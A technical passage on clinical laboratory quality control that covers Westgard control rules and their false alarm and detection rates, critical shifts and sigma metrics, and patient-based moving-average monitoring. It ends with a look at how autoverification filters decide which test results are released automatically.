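When the analyzer is stable, control values follow roughly a normal distribution, and 95.45% of them fall within 2 SD of the mean. One control therefore breaks the 1-2s rule by chance 4.55% of the time. If the laboratory measures N independent controls and rejects the run when any of them breaks the rule, the false alarm rate is:

1 − 0.9545^N

That gives 4.6% for one control, 8.9% for two, 13.0% for three and 17.0% for four. Westgard's *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* gives slightly higher figures of 9%, 14% and 18% for two, three and four controls.

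Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. A laboratory that measures two controls for each of 20 tests can expect 1.8 false alarms from the 40 measurements in each round, and the chance of at least one is 84%. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) uses the same example to argue that laboratories should not reject runs at 2 SD by default.

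With a limit of 3 SD, the false alarm rate falls to 0.27% for one control and 1.1% for four, but more real errors go undetected. Suppose the analyzer shifts upward by 2 SD. The upper limit of +3 SD is then only 1 SD above the new mean. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values lie more than 1 SD above the mean, so one measurement has about that chance of revealing the shift. With a 2 SD limit the chance would be 50%, because the limit would lie at the new mean.

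The average number of measurements until a signal is 1 divided by the chance of a signal at each one. With one control a day and a 3 SD limit, a false alarm occurs about once a year, and a persistent 2 SD shift takes six days to detect on average. A 2 SD limit detects the shift in two days on average but gives a false alarm about every three weeks.

These rates hold only if the laboratory has the right mean and SD. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* examined 96 sets of control data and found that a traditional three-rule protocol had false alarm rates of 26% to 51%. Most false signals were on the low side, which suggests that the lower limit was too high. An error of 1 SD in the assumed mean raises the false alarm rate of a 2 SD limit from 4.6% to 16%.

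### Power functions

A power function plots the chance of a signal against the size of the error. At an error of zero, the curve shows the false alarm rate. For a single control, a limit of L and a shift of d, both in SD, the height of the curve is:

P(signal) = 1 − Φ(L − d) + Φ(−L − d)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. An ideal curve would stay at zero for harmless errors and jump to 100% for harmful ones. Real curves rise gradually, so every rule sometimes signals a harmless shift and sometimes misses a harmful one.

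Signal rates for combined rules are harder to calculate because some rules depend on earlier values. *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) therefore uses simulation, counting the signals in a million measurements of one control for each size of shift. The table gives some of the paper's rates per measurement. The last row, calculated with the formula above, is for a single limit with the same false alarm rate as the full set of rules.

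| Rule | No shift | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift | 3 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 0.28% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 2-2s | 0.09% | 2.2% | 16.7% | 38.4% |
| 4-1s | 0.11% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 23.6% |
| 10-x | 0.10% | 3.4% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| R-4s | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-3s and 2-2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 58.6% |
| All five | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| Single limit at 2.73 SD | 0.63% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 60.6% |

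The rates for 2-2s, 4-1s and 10-x level off because each signal uses up several measurements. Even a huge shift can trigger 10-x only once every ten measurements.

Compared with 1-3s alone, the full set of five rules nearly doubles the chance of detecting a 2 SD shift, but it also more than doubles the false alarms. At the same false alarm rate (last row), the five rules are clearly better than a single limit for a 1 SD shift, somewhat better for 2 SD and no better for 3 SD. They are therefore worth using mainly when small shifts matter. Walker and colleagues point out that when small shifts do not matter, the signals they cause also waste effort. If a 1 SD shift were harmless, the full set would still give an unproductive signal at 7.7% of measurements.

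They recommend leaving R-4s out of a set meant to detect shifts, and they doubt that 10-x is useful. The simulation did not test R-4s on random errors, which Westgard and colleagues intended it to detect, but the rule adds little for those errors too. If an analyzer's SD doubled, 1-3s with two controls would signal in 24.9% of runs, and adding R-4s would raise this to 26.6%.

Much of the theory behind these rules comes from a 1977 paper by Westgard and colleagues. *Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* (1993) showed that a fundamental formula in that paper was wrong, although the results derived from it were "not seriously wrong". The error does not affect the simulated rates in the table, because a simulation counts signals directly.

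The 1993 article also found that, for every type of error it examined, a well-chosen cumulative sum, or cusum, was nearly as good as the best method. A cusum adds up the differences between the control values and their expected mean. After an upward shift of 1 SD, the differences from ten measurements add up to about 10 SD on average, while without a shift the sum usually stays within about 6 SD of zero. The cusum uses the size and direction of every deviation, whereas 10-x uses only the direction. Walker and colleagues note that clinical laboratories nevertheless rarely use cusums.

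### How large an error matters to the patient

To choose among the rules, a laboratory has to know how large a shift would harm patients. The starting point is the allowable total error (TEa), the largest error that would not affect a medical decision. The critical shift is the shift that would push 5% of results beyond the TEa. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.65 SD above the mean. The mean can therefore move up until it is 1.65 SD below the allowable limit. If the method already has a constant error, or bias, that uses up part of the distance:

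critical shift = (TEa − bias) / SD − 1.65

Westgard's 2003 review gives the example of a cholesterol test with a TEa of 10%, a bias of 1% and an SD of 2% of the mean. The critical shift is (10 − 1) / 2 − 1.65, or 2.85 SD. He recommends a procedure that detects the critical shift at least 90% of the time and has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, preferably 1%. The table applies the power function to five simple procedures.

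| Control limit | Controls per run | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting 2.85 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | 2 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 3 SD | 4 | 1.1% | 90% |
| 2.5 SD | 2 | 2.5% | 87% |
| 2.5 SD | 4 | 4.9% | 98% |
| 2 SD | 2 | 8.9% | 96% |

The 2 SD limit detects the critical shift but gives too many false alarms. Westgard chose four controls with either a 2.5 SD limit or a combination of rules. Four controls with a 3 SD limit barely reach 90% detection in this calculation, which leaves no margin if the SD is slightly larger than the laboratory thinks.

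More precise methods are easier to monitor. With an SD of 1% instead of 2%, the critical shift for cholesterol would be 7.35 SD, and almost any rule would detect it at once. Westgard describes an analyzer that performed 18 tests. Fourteen of them needed only two controls and a limit of 3.5 SD, but calcium needed a second measuring channel so that the laboratory could measure every sample twice.

Laboratories often summarize a method by its sigma metric, (TEa − bias) / SD, which is the critical shift plus 1.65. The cholesterol test has a sigma of 4.5. Laboratories can monitor a high-sigma method with simple rules and few controls, but they need more rules and more controls as sigma falls.

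A 2025 dispute shows how people can confuse a method's quality with the quality of its monitoring. In *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025) reported adopting stricter rules for five protein tests. After two months, the average sigma had barely changed, from 3.75 to 3.77, and they concluded that the new rules had not improved monitoring. In *Reply to Christelli et al*, Westgard and Bayat (2025) replied that rules detect faults but don't improve the method, just as a smoke detector doesn't make a house less flammable. They calculated that, for one of the tests, the new rules had raised the chance of detecting a critical error from 15% to 69%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%.

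The reply is right that sigma was the wrong measure of success. But Cristelli and colleagues also reported that values often fell on the same side of the mean 8, 10 or 12 times in a row, which made the rules against such runs hard for staff to follow. Either the assumed mean was slightly off or the tests had small real shifts. The laboratory would have had to compare the shifts with the critical size to decide whether to respond.

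The TEa is the weak point of the calculation because no generally accepted values exist. Gruber and colleagues say the best basis would be studies of how errors affect patients, but such studies exist for only a few tests. For other tests, laboratories rely on natural variation between samples or on what current analyzers can achieve. A study in the EuroMedLab congress's *Poster Abstracts* (2025) found that the same test could rate as world-class or unacceptable depending on the source of the TEa. If the allowable error for cholesterol were 6% instead of 10%, the critical shift would be 0.85 SD, and the procedure with four controls and a 2.5 SD limit would detect the critical shift 19% of the time instead of 98%.

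### Why 2 SD limits persist

Shewhart regarded 2 SD as a warning limit, and the 1981 rules used it only as a signal to check the other rules. In *What we get rong about Westgard Rules* (Sten Westgard, 2025), the company Westgard QC dropped the 2 SD limit even as a warning, because laboratories now run so many tests that it causes too many false warnings. In Sten Westgard's 2025 survey, 52% of laboratories used 2 SD limits for all tests and 80% used them for at least some, down from 59% and 85% in 2021. Most laboratories that used the limits rejected runs because of them. A maker of control samples supported the survey, and laboratories chose whether to respond, so the figures may not represent laboratories in general.

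The practice persists partly out of habit. Westgard's 2003 review suggests it also persists because laboratories have learned to deal with false alarms by measuring the control again. In the 2025 survey, 75% did so.

Critics understate the case for repeating a control measurement once. If a laboratory rejects a run only when both the first value and the repeat exceed 2 SD, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%, and the chance of detecting a 2 SD shift is still 25%, compared with 16% for a single measurement with a 3 SD limit. However, a repeat detects random error poorly. If the analyzer's SD doubles, both values exceed 2 SD only 10% of the time, compared with 13% for a single measurement with a 3 SD limit. Gruber and colleagues warn against repeats from the same vial for this reason. They recommend opening a fresh vial, which also shows whether the first one had spoiled.

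Repeating the control until it passes removes most of the protection. With a 2 SD shift, each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass. Just over 5% of the surveyed laboratories said they repeat as often as necessary. Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* adds that every such sequence ends with an acceptable value, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the first signal was real.

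The survey also found that a third of laboratories had an out-of-control signal every day, up from 23% in 2021. This doesn't necessarily mean that analyzers have become worse, because with 2 SD limits, a laboratory that runs 20 tests would have a signal on most days even if every analyzer worked perfectly.

When a fresh vial confirms the fault, Gruber and colleagues advise staff to stop reporting results, correct the cause and then look for patients who received wrong results. Staff retest stored patient samples in batches of ten, working backward from the signal until a batch needs no corrections. Retesting can take a lot of work, which is another reason to avoid false alarms. Fewer than a third of the surveyed laboratories retest all patients' samples after a rejected run, and 37% retest small groups.

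### The 2025 international recommendations

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) issued new recommendations on quality control in 2025. James Westgard's *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC* (2025) describes them. They keep control charts, the Westgard rules and the sigma metric, and they require each laboratory to plan how often it measures controls and how many patients' results it produces in between. The laboratory should base this plan on how serious an error would be, how soon doctors act on the result and whether it could repeat the test. A blood gas sample, for example, may no longer be usable by the time someone discovers a fault. Westgard welcomes the emphasis on planning but criticizes the guidance on measurement uncertainty as incomplete.

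*Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories* (2025), a perspective from the Italian Society of Clinical Pathology and Laboratory Medicine, rejects the recommendations. It argues that they deviate from ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, and considers them "not useful". The society instead recommends abandoning the 1-2s rule and reducing false alarms to a few a day, so that staff can investigate each one properly.

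Other critics object that limits based on an analyzer's usual variation may not reflect what doctors need. If the cholesterol test had an SD of 5% instead of 2%, about 5% of its results would be off by more than the allowable 10% even while the analyzer was stable, and a chart based on that SD would show nothing unusual. The objection is sound for laboratories that apply the same rules to every test. It is weaker against Westgard's planning method, which starts from the allowable error and would identify this test as too imprecise.

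A newer approach limits the expected number of wrong results instead of aiming for a fixed chance of detection. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) used a chart that matches control rules to the number of samples between controls, to keep the expected number of unreliable patient results below one. If a fault begins just after a control and makes 5% of results unacceptable, the laboratory must run the next control within 20 patient samples to keep the expected number of bad results from exceeding one, even if that control is certain to reveal the fault. Better rules cannot make up for a long interval, because the laboratory may have released the bad results before the next control.

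### Errors that control samples miss

Control samples test an analyzer only when staff measure them. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a clot or debris in the pipette, which may spoil a few patients' results and be gone before the next control. Gradual faults can also begin between controls. In the French *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021) accept, based on their own experience, that an analyzer is probably still stable for a few hours and fewer than 50 tests after the last control. Laboratories can also watch for shifts between controls by averaging patients' results.

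*Analytical robustness of nine common assays*, by Neubig, Grotevendt and colleagues, examined how much individual results can vary while controls are acceptable. Analyzers at a German university hospital measured 237,261 patient samples twice, and the study included only measurements with valid controls. The two results agreed to within 3.2% for 95% of calcium pairs and to within 10.3% for 95% of creatinine pairs. About a quarter of creatinine pairs differed by more than 5%.

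Most of these differences were probably not sudden faults. If a single creatinine measurement has an SD of 3.7%, 5% of pairs would differ by more than 10.3% by chance alone, and the hospital's controls showed SDs in that range. The study therefore mainly shows how much ordinary imprecision can occur while control results are acceptable, and it gives no clear count of the isolated errors that controls missed.

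Control samples also cannot show whose blood is in a patient's tube or what happened to it before analysis. On the morning of the knee patient's mix-up, every control result could have been perfect even if every tube had the wrong name on it. Controls would not reveal that a sample had been diluted with saline either, because the analyzer measures the diluted blood correctly.

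## Running averages of patient results

Between two control measurements, an analyzer can report hundreds of patients' results. If it starts to read every sodium 2 mmol/L too high, the average sodium result rises by the same amount. Patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) methods look for such shifts in running statistics of patients' results. Hoffmann and Waid proposed an early form, the "average of normals", in 1965. Paxton (2020) reports that blood-count laboratories have long used a version called Bull's algorithm, partly because they once lacked good, stable control material. Chemistry laboratories had such material and mostly kept using it.

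### How to build a running average

A laboratory first chooses which results to include. It excludes control samples and often patients from wards such as dialysis, where results vary too much. Many laboratories then set truncation limits and ignore any result outside them, because one extreme value can shift the average. If the usual sodium average is 140 mmol/L, one patient with a sodium of 180 mmol/L raises the average of 20 results by 2 mmol/L, as much as the fault in the example.

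Truncation can also hide a large fault. Suppose the laboratory ignores sodium results above 160 mmol/L and the analyzer begins to read 20% high. A true value of 140 becomes 168, so the software discards almost every faulty result and no alarm sounds. A 10% error would turn 140 into 154, which stays in the average, so the chart would show the fault. Replacing each extreme value with the limit avoids the problem, because a result of 168 then counts as 160 and still raises the average.

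The simplest running average is the mean of the latest n results:

z_t = (x_t + x_{t−1} + … + x_{t−n+1}) / n

Each new result x_t enters the calculation and the oldest one drops out. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps all past results but gives older ones less and less weight:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A low λ makes the average smoother but slower to react. Some laboratories use a moving median instead, because a single extreme result hardly affects it.

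The laboratory then sets an upper and a lower limit for the average and decides what staff will do when the average crosses one.

### How many results to average

An average varies less than the results that go into it. If results are independent and each has an SD of σ, the average of n results has an SD of σ/√n. For sodium, with a between-patient SD of 3 mmol/L, the average of 20 results has an SD of 3/√20, or 0.67 mmol/L, so limits at 3 SD lie 2.0 mmol/L above and below the usual average. A fault that shifts every result by 2 mmol/L, which is less than the ordinary difference between two patients, therefore moves the average to the limit.

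The table repeats the calculation for other windows. The fourth column gives the chance that the average exceeds the limit once every result in the window includes a 2 mmol/L error. The last column gives the number of results with a 6 mmol/L error needed to bring the average to the limit, ignoring chance variation.

| Results in window | SD of average (mmol/L) | Limit at 3 SD | Chance of signal, 2 mmol/L error | Results to reach limit, 6 mmol/L error |
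|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | ±4.0 | 7% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.95 | ±2.8 | 19% | 5 |
| 20 | 0.67 | ±2.0 | 49% | 7 |
| 50 | 0.42 | ±1.3 | 96% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.30 | ±0.9 | Over 99% | 15 |

A long window detects smaller errors but delays the alarm for large ones, because more correct results dilute the faulty ones. After k results with an error of δ, the average over a window of n results has moved by kδ/n. It reaches the limit of 3σ/√n when k = 3σ√n/δ, so the delay grows with the square root of the window length.

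An EWMA reduces this delay somewhat. With λ = 2/(n + 1), it has the same SD as a simple average of n results but puts more weight on the latest ones. For n = 20, λ is about 0.095, and the EWMA crosses the limit five results after a 6 mmol/L error begins, instead of seven.

Limits used in practice are wider than those the formula gives. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* (Lukić and Ignjatović, 2022) describes an outpatient laboratory in Belgrade that averaged 25 sodium results and set limits of 137 and 142 mmol/L. These are 2.5 on either side of the midpoint, while the formula gives 1.8. *Moving average quality control of routine chemistry and hematology parameters* (van Andel, Henricks and colleagues, 2022) reports initial limits of 133.4 and 146.1 at a Dutch university hospital for a window of 10, which is 6.4 on either side, while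 the formula gives 2.8. The limits are wider partly because both laboratories chose ones that would cause very few false alarms on past data. Hospital patients also vary more than outpatients, and their results do not arrive in random order because samples from one ward tend to reach the analyzer together.

### The number of patients affected before detection

The usual measure of delay is the number of patient results affected before error detection (NPed). It counts the results the analyzer measures between the start of a fault and the alarm. Laboratories report its average (ANPed) or median (MNPed) over many simulated faults.

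*Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, written by Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues on behalf of an international committee, explains the simulation. The laboratory collects at least six months of past results, covering at least two lots of reagent, and removes any period with a known fault. It uses one part of this data to choose the settings and keeps the rest for testing. Running the chart on the second part, unaltered, gives the false alarm rate. In the paper's sodium example, with a window of 20 results, 7 of 1,000 averages fell outside the limits.

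Staff then add an error to every result from some point onward and count the results until the alarm. Loh and colleagues added 3 mmol/L, the allowable error for sodium in an Australasian quality program. The alarm came after 10 results from one starting point and 11 from another, and after 7 when they subtracted 3 mmol/L instead. A laboratory repeats this from many starting points, in both directions, and for several sizes of error. It must add the error before truncation, or the test will not reveal faults that truncation hides.

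Tighter limits lower the ANPed but cause more false alarms. Loh and colleagues suggest keeping the ANPed below the number of samples between control measurements, since otherwise the next control might reveal the fault just as early.

The table shows simulation results for four of the ten analytes in Belgrade. Each error is the largest that US regulations allow for the test, as a percentage.

| Analyte | Tests per day | Error | Median (maximum) results, downward error | Median (maximum) results, upward error |
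|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 39 | 4% | 14 (18) | 7 (10) |
| Potassium | 42 | 18% | 8 (13) | 9 (18) |
| Cholesterol | 96 | 10% | 44 (134) | 65 (225) |
| Creatinine | 103 | 15% | 20 (44) | 86 (360) |

Detection can take much longer than the median. An upward error in creatinine took 86 results to detect in the median simulation but 360 in the worst one, which is about three and a half days of testing. Upward errors are probably harder to detect because a few patients with kidney disease occasionally push the average up, so the upper limit has to be far from the usual value.

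A simulated error also begins suddenly and stays constant, whereas real faults may grow slowly or come and go. Mark Cervinski, who runs the chemistry laboratory at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, told Paxton that some last only 10 to 40 minutes. Control samples would usually miss such a fault, and a running average can catch it only if enough patient samples pass through the analyzer in that time.

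The NPed counts affected results whether or not a doctor has seen them. LabCorp, a large US laboratory company, holds each result until the rest of its block, typically 50 results, has been measured and passed the rules. This delay protects patients only from faults that the chart can detect, although Alex Katayev, a director there, told Paxton that it stops any compromised result from going out. With the sodium figures above and a window of 50, an error of 1 mmol/L would push the average past the limit only about a quarter of the time. Hospitals often cannot wait for a whole block, because doctors need the results at once.

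### Two evaluations in working laboratories

Van Rossum and van den Broek ran moving averages around the clock at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and investigated the alarms, as they report in *Ten-Month Evaluation of the Routine Application of Patient Moving Average* (2020). Lukić and Ignjatović did the same on a smaller scale in Belgrade, where only one biochemist could see the alarms.

| | Netherlands Cancer Institute | Belgrade |
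|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months | 6 months |
| Tests monitored | 16 | 10 |
| Averages calculated | About 670,000 | 73,059 |
| Alarms | 202 (0.030%) | 17 (0.023%) |
| Alarms per week | 4.67 | 0.65 |
| Test with most alarms | Sodium | Sodium (5 of 17) |

When an alarm sounded in the Dutch laboratory, a technician measured a control sample and then retested four patients' samples. The technician chose samples with high results if the average had crossed the upper limit, and samples with low results if it had crossed the lower limit. Retesting could reveal a temporary fault that had ended before anyone measured the control. The technician also looked for other explanations, such as one patient with extreme results.

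Among the alarms with a complete, documented investigation, 26.0% revealed an error larger than the allowable bias, and 13.7% revealed one larger than the allowable total error. In 9.2% of cases, staff immediately corrected a technical problem. By comparison, the best delta check in the Calgary simulation would have a PPV of at most about 5% at realistic rates of mix-ups. A yield of 26% is good for an automatic check, especially in a cancer hospital, where van Rossum says the many abnormal results make running averages less effective. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells the software that the laboratory used to choose its settings.

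The 17 Belgrade alarms were less productive. Nine came from patients whose results were truly abnormal, including people with very high cholesterol. Two came from bad samples, one diluted with saline and one full of fat. Investigators found a small shift in the analyzer behind two sodium alarms and no cause for the remaining four. Lukić and Ignjatović don't regard the nine alarms from abnormal patients as false, because those results were unusual. For a laboratory that wants to find errors, though, the useful alarms were the four traced to bad samples or the analyzer shift.

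Even the two sodium shifts were minor. The control values had moved by only 0.4 and 0.5 SD, too little to break any control rule. When staff recalibrated the analyzer and retested all the day's samples, no patient's result changed by more than the allowable 4 mmol/L.

Both alarm rates are low largely because the laboratories set their limits to keep alarms rare on past data. Neither evaluation could measure how many faults the charts missed.

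The benefit was clearer at the Dutch university hospital, where an alarm for free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, led staff to measure a control and find it out of range. Fewer people were having the test during the COVID-19 pandemic, so each pack of reagent stayed in use for longer and the results had drifted. The alarm came about six hours before the next scheduled control and may have prevented up to 80 wrong results. But the method did not suit the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, because the chart could not detect an error of 40% even after many results.

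### When the patients change instead of the analyzer

The main objection to running averages is that a change in who is tested looks like a fault. The expected average is the sum of two unknowns:

expected average = patients' true average + analyzer's error

The chart shows only the combined effect of analyzer error and patient mix. If outpatients average 140 mmol/L sodium and inpatients 137, a mixture with 30% inpatients averages 139.1. When the morning samples arrive from the wards and a window of 20 fills with inpatients, the average falls by 2.1 mmol/L and crosses the 3 SD limit, even though the analyzer is working properly.

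Laboratories can reduce the problem by leaving out the patients who cause it. At the Dutch university hospital, the calcium chart initially gave 22 alarms a month, mostly because of patients in intensive care, the emergency room, acute internal medicine and the transplant unit. Staff excluded those departments and slightly widened the limits, which cut alarms to 0.7 a month. For reticulocytes (young red blood cells), excluding babies under one year old and adjusting the other settings cut alarms from 7 a month to 0.3. Van Andel and colleagues had tuned the settings on a full year of past results, but they still had to change them for every test once the charts were running.

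An analyzer that reads 3% high affects every sample, so a chart of only outpatients' results can reveal a fault that also affects intensive care. The laboratory can therefore exclude patients whose results vary widely, although detection takes longer because fewer results enter the average each hour. Excluding patients by ward or age also avoids the weakness of truncation, where a large analyzer error can push results past the limits and out of the average.

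Laboratories can also keep separate charts for different patient groups. Dartmouth-Hitchcock tracks calcium averages for all patients, for inpatients and for outpatients. In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to group 144 departments of a Beijing hospital by the mean and SD of their creatinine results, and kept the 124 with low averages. They also tested a chart of the ratio between the running averages of two analyzers. A change in patient mix affects both analyzers similarly, so the ratio stays close to 1, but a fault in one analyzer changes it.

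The table shows how often each chart signaled when the researchers added an error to one analyzer's results. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered results at which the chart signaled.

| Chart | Signals, error of 5.28 µmol/L | False alarms | Signals, error of 10.56 µmol/L | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All departments | 6.8% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| Low-average departments | 15.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
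| Ratio of two analyzers | 28.8% | 11.6% | 70.2% | 27.9% |

The chart of all departments signaled hardly more often with the smaller error than with no error. But that error is about 7% of the average creatinine, which is less than the 12% that Chinese standards allow. For the larger error, which is about 15% and exceeds the standard, grouping the departments more than doubled the share of signals without adding false alarms.

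The ratio chart detects more faults but gives too many false alarms for routine use. Wei and colleagues think many of these alarms were aftereffects, since a running average takes time to return to normal after a fault ends. A ratio also can't reveal a fault that affects both analyzers equally, such as a bad lot of reagent.

Choosing a more uniform group of patients does not always reduce the number of alerts. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data*, a study of five blood-count measures in seven hospitals, describes a method that excluded about 47% of results to leave a core group of similar patients. In that study, alerts from the EWMA chart fell from 92 to 69, but alerts under the 1-3s rule rose from 64 to 84, so the total hardly changed.

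### Predicting each patient's result

A laboratory can keep unusual patients in the average by using a model to predict each patient's result from information such as age, sex, ward and diagnosis. The chart then averages the differences between the measured and predicted values. A high creatinine from the kidney ward causes no alarm, because the model predicted a high value for that patient.

The gain depends on how much of the variation between patients the model can explain. For an error of δ to reach a 3 SD limit, the window must contain n = (3σ/δ)² results, where σ is the standard deviation of patient results. For a 2 mmol/L error in sodium with a σ of 3 mmol/L, n is about 20. If the model's predictions explained half of the variance σ², a window of 10 would be enough.

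Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC*, tested this approach on six tumor markers at another Beijing hospital. Tumor markers are hard to monitor with running averages because most people have low values and a few have extremely high ones. A small neural network predicted each result from a baseline value and the patient's age, sex, department and diagnosis, and an EWMA tracked the differences between predicted and actual results. The researchers set the limits of this chart and of an ordinary EWMA so that 0.1% of results would trigger false alarms, then added errors of 25% and 50% in both directions.

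The neural network reduced the number of affected results by 62% on average. For CA19-9, a marker used in pancreatic cancer, a downward error of 25% of the median value affected 53 results before detection instead of 102. Neither method detected an upward error of the same size. Each average came from only ten simulated runs, excluding the slowest, and only half of the differences between the methods were statistically significant. For one marker, both charts gave false alarms on 0.5% of results, five times the target, until the researchers widened the limits.

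Su and colleagues also ran both charts on live results. In one case, a real error occurred when delayed processing of a batch of samples raised the results of a different tumor marker, and the neural network's chart gave a warning one day before the ordinary chart.

A model trained on one hospital's patients may predict badly elsewhere. Liang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on about 10 million results from eight hospitals and tested it on three others. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, by Lorde and colleagues, describes how Liang's group fed the output of a decision tree into an EWMA and added errors from −50% to +50% to the results of ten blood-count and chemistry tests. The tree mostly did better than both an ordinary EWMA and a linear prediction model, except on red cell count. Because the model was tested on new hospitals, this study gives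 stronger evidence than the tumor marker study that the approach can transfer, although the errors were again simulated.

Prediction only partly answers the objection. If a hospital opens a new clinic or doctors start ordering a test for different reasons, the model's predictions may be wrong, and its errors will look like a fault in the analyzer. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn that such models may learn patterns that hold in only one laboratory, and call for tests at several centers and careful control of false alarms.

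### Counting failed delta checks

A patient's earlier result can also serve as the prediction. The delta check uses it to test one result at a time, and Yilmaz and colleagues adapted the method to check the analyzer. A single result may fail a delta check because of illness or a swapped tube, but if many patients in a row fail in the same direction, the analyzer is a more likely cause.

The method gives each creatinine result a score. A rise of more than 19% since the patient's last result scores +1, a fall of more than 19% scores −1, and a smaller change scores 0. The software adds the scores of the latest 20 patients who have an earlier result and divides the sum by 20 to get a percentage. It raises an alarm when the percentage reaches +35% (seven more scored rises than falls) or −30% three times in a row.

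In normal operation, rises and falls roughly cancel out. About 17% of the patients in the study failed the delta check in either direction without any analyzer fault. If changes follow a normal distribution, their SD is about 14%. When the analyzer reads 15% high, a true rise of only 3.5% is enough to exceed the limit, because 1.035 × 1.15 is 1.19. About 40% of patients would then score +1 and 2% would score −1, for a net score of about 38%, just above the alarm limit.

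Yilmaz and colleagues tested the method on a week of results from a 1,000-bed hospital in Ankara. It detected 96% of the simulated errors. An upward error of 15% affected a median of 34 patients before the alarm, and a downward error affected 29. The median delay was 18 minutes. These figures include the third of patients who had no usable earlier result and so could not contribute to the score.

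The method's weakness is false alarms. Of 55 batches without added errors, each containing about 100 results, 8 triggered an alarm, for a specificity of 86%. The batches came from a single week, so one test produced about one false alarm a day. The researchers set the alarm limits using the same week of results, which may make the method look better than it is. They still consider the trade-off acceptable. An alarm sends a text message to three specialists, and the initial review takes about five minutes.

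Comparing patients with their own earlier results makes the chart less sensitive to who is tested, but changes in treatment can still affect it. For example, if many inpatients receive fluids before their next blood draw, their creatinine may fall at the same time. The comparison also detects sudden faults better than slow ones. Half of the earlier results were no more than 14 days old, so an analyzer that drifted by 15% over a year would change most patients' comparisons only slightly. If a sudden fault lasted for weeks, it would affect more and more of the earlier results too, and the measured difference would shrink.

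In the simulation, all four of the hospital's analyzers developed the same error at once. If only one were faulty, the others' correct results would dilute the signal, as they would in an ordinary average. An error of 2 mmol/L in one of four equally busy analyzers moves their combined sodium average by only 0.5 mmol/L, so it is better to keep a separate chart for each analyzer.

### Why laboratories still use control samples

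Katayev told Paxton that LabCorp had cut its use of control materials by 75 to 80% and saved millions of dollars a year. Westgard doubts that running averages will replace controls (*Trying your patience while trying out Patient-Based QC*, 2020). A laboratory needs to know that an analyzer works before measuring the day's first patients, when it has no new results to average. It also needs controls to investigate an alarm, as the Dutch evaluations show. A control sample's result does not depend on which patients are tested, so it can help distinguish a faulty analyzer from a change in patients.

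His other criticism is that the method is too complicated for most laboratories, which already struggle to apply simpler control rules well. He cites a survey of 21 US academic laboratories in which three were interested in patient-based methods, and one had tried them and found them of no use. Paxton describes a children's hospital in Chicago where the server could not store the data from just two tests and a Windows update then disabled the software. The hospital later built its own display of running averages.

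Regulation also limits the savings. In *Improving the efficiency of quality control in clinical laboratory*, Duan, Badrick and colleagues point out that laboratories must measure control samples anyway, so a separate running average adds work. They propose a single system that combines control samples with running averages.

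## Automatic release of results and human review of held ones

The checks described so far produce warnings, but a laboratory must still decide which results to send to the doctor. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory tests about 8,000 specimens a day and produces an average of about one result per second, according to Titus. Staff could not read them all carefully, so the laboratory uses autoverification, in which software compares each result with a set of rules, releases it if it passes and otherwise holds it for a technologist. This is the laboratory's check between an input and an action, since a doctor may treat a patient because of a result that nobody in the laboratory has seen.

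### One result through the filters

Suppose a patient's potassium is 5.7 mmol/L, slightly above the normal range. The table shows how this result moves through a typical set of filters. The limits are invented.

| Filter | What the software finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Control status | The latest potassium controls were within their limits | Pass |
| Instrument flags | The analyzer reported no clot, short sample or reagent fault | Pass |
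| Sample quality | The hemolysis index is 15, and the limit for potassium is 50 | Pass |
| Plausible range | The laboratory releases values from 3.0 to 6.0 | Pass |
| Critical value | Values above 6.5 need an urgent call to the doctor | Pass |
| Delta check | Potassium was 4.3 two days ago; the rise of 33% exceeds the limit of 20% | Hold |
| Consistency with other tests | Calcium is low, which together with high potassium suggests EDTA contamination | Hold |

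Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* say that a result must satisfy every rule, so the order of the filters does not change which results pass. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists much the same filters for a hospital system in Türkiye.

If this patient had no recent potassium result, the delta check would have nothing to compare the new one with. Under the Croatian test sheet, the software should release such a result if it meets all the other criteria. Only the consistency rule would then stop the contaminated sample. But a missing age or sex always blocks automatic release, because normal values often depend on them. Designers of any automatic gate have to decide, for each check, whether an input passes or waits when the check cannot run.

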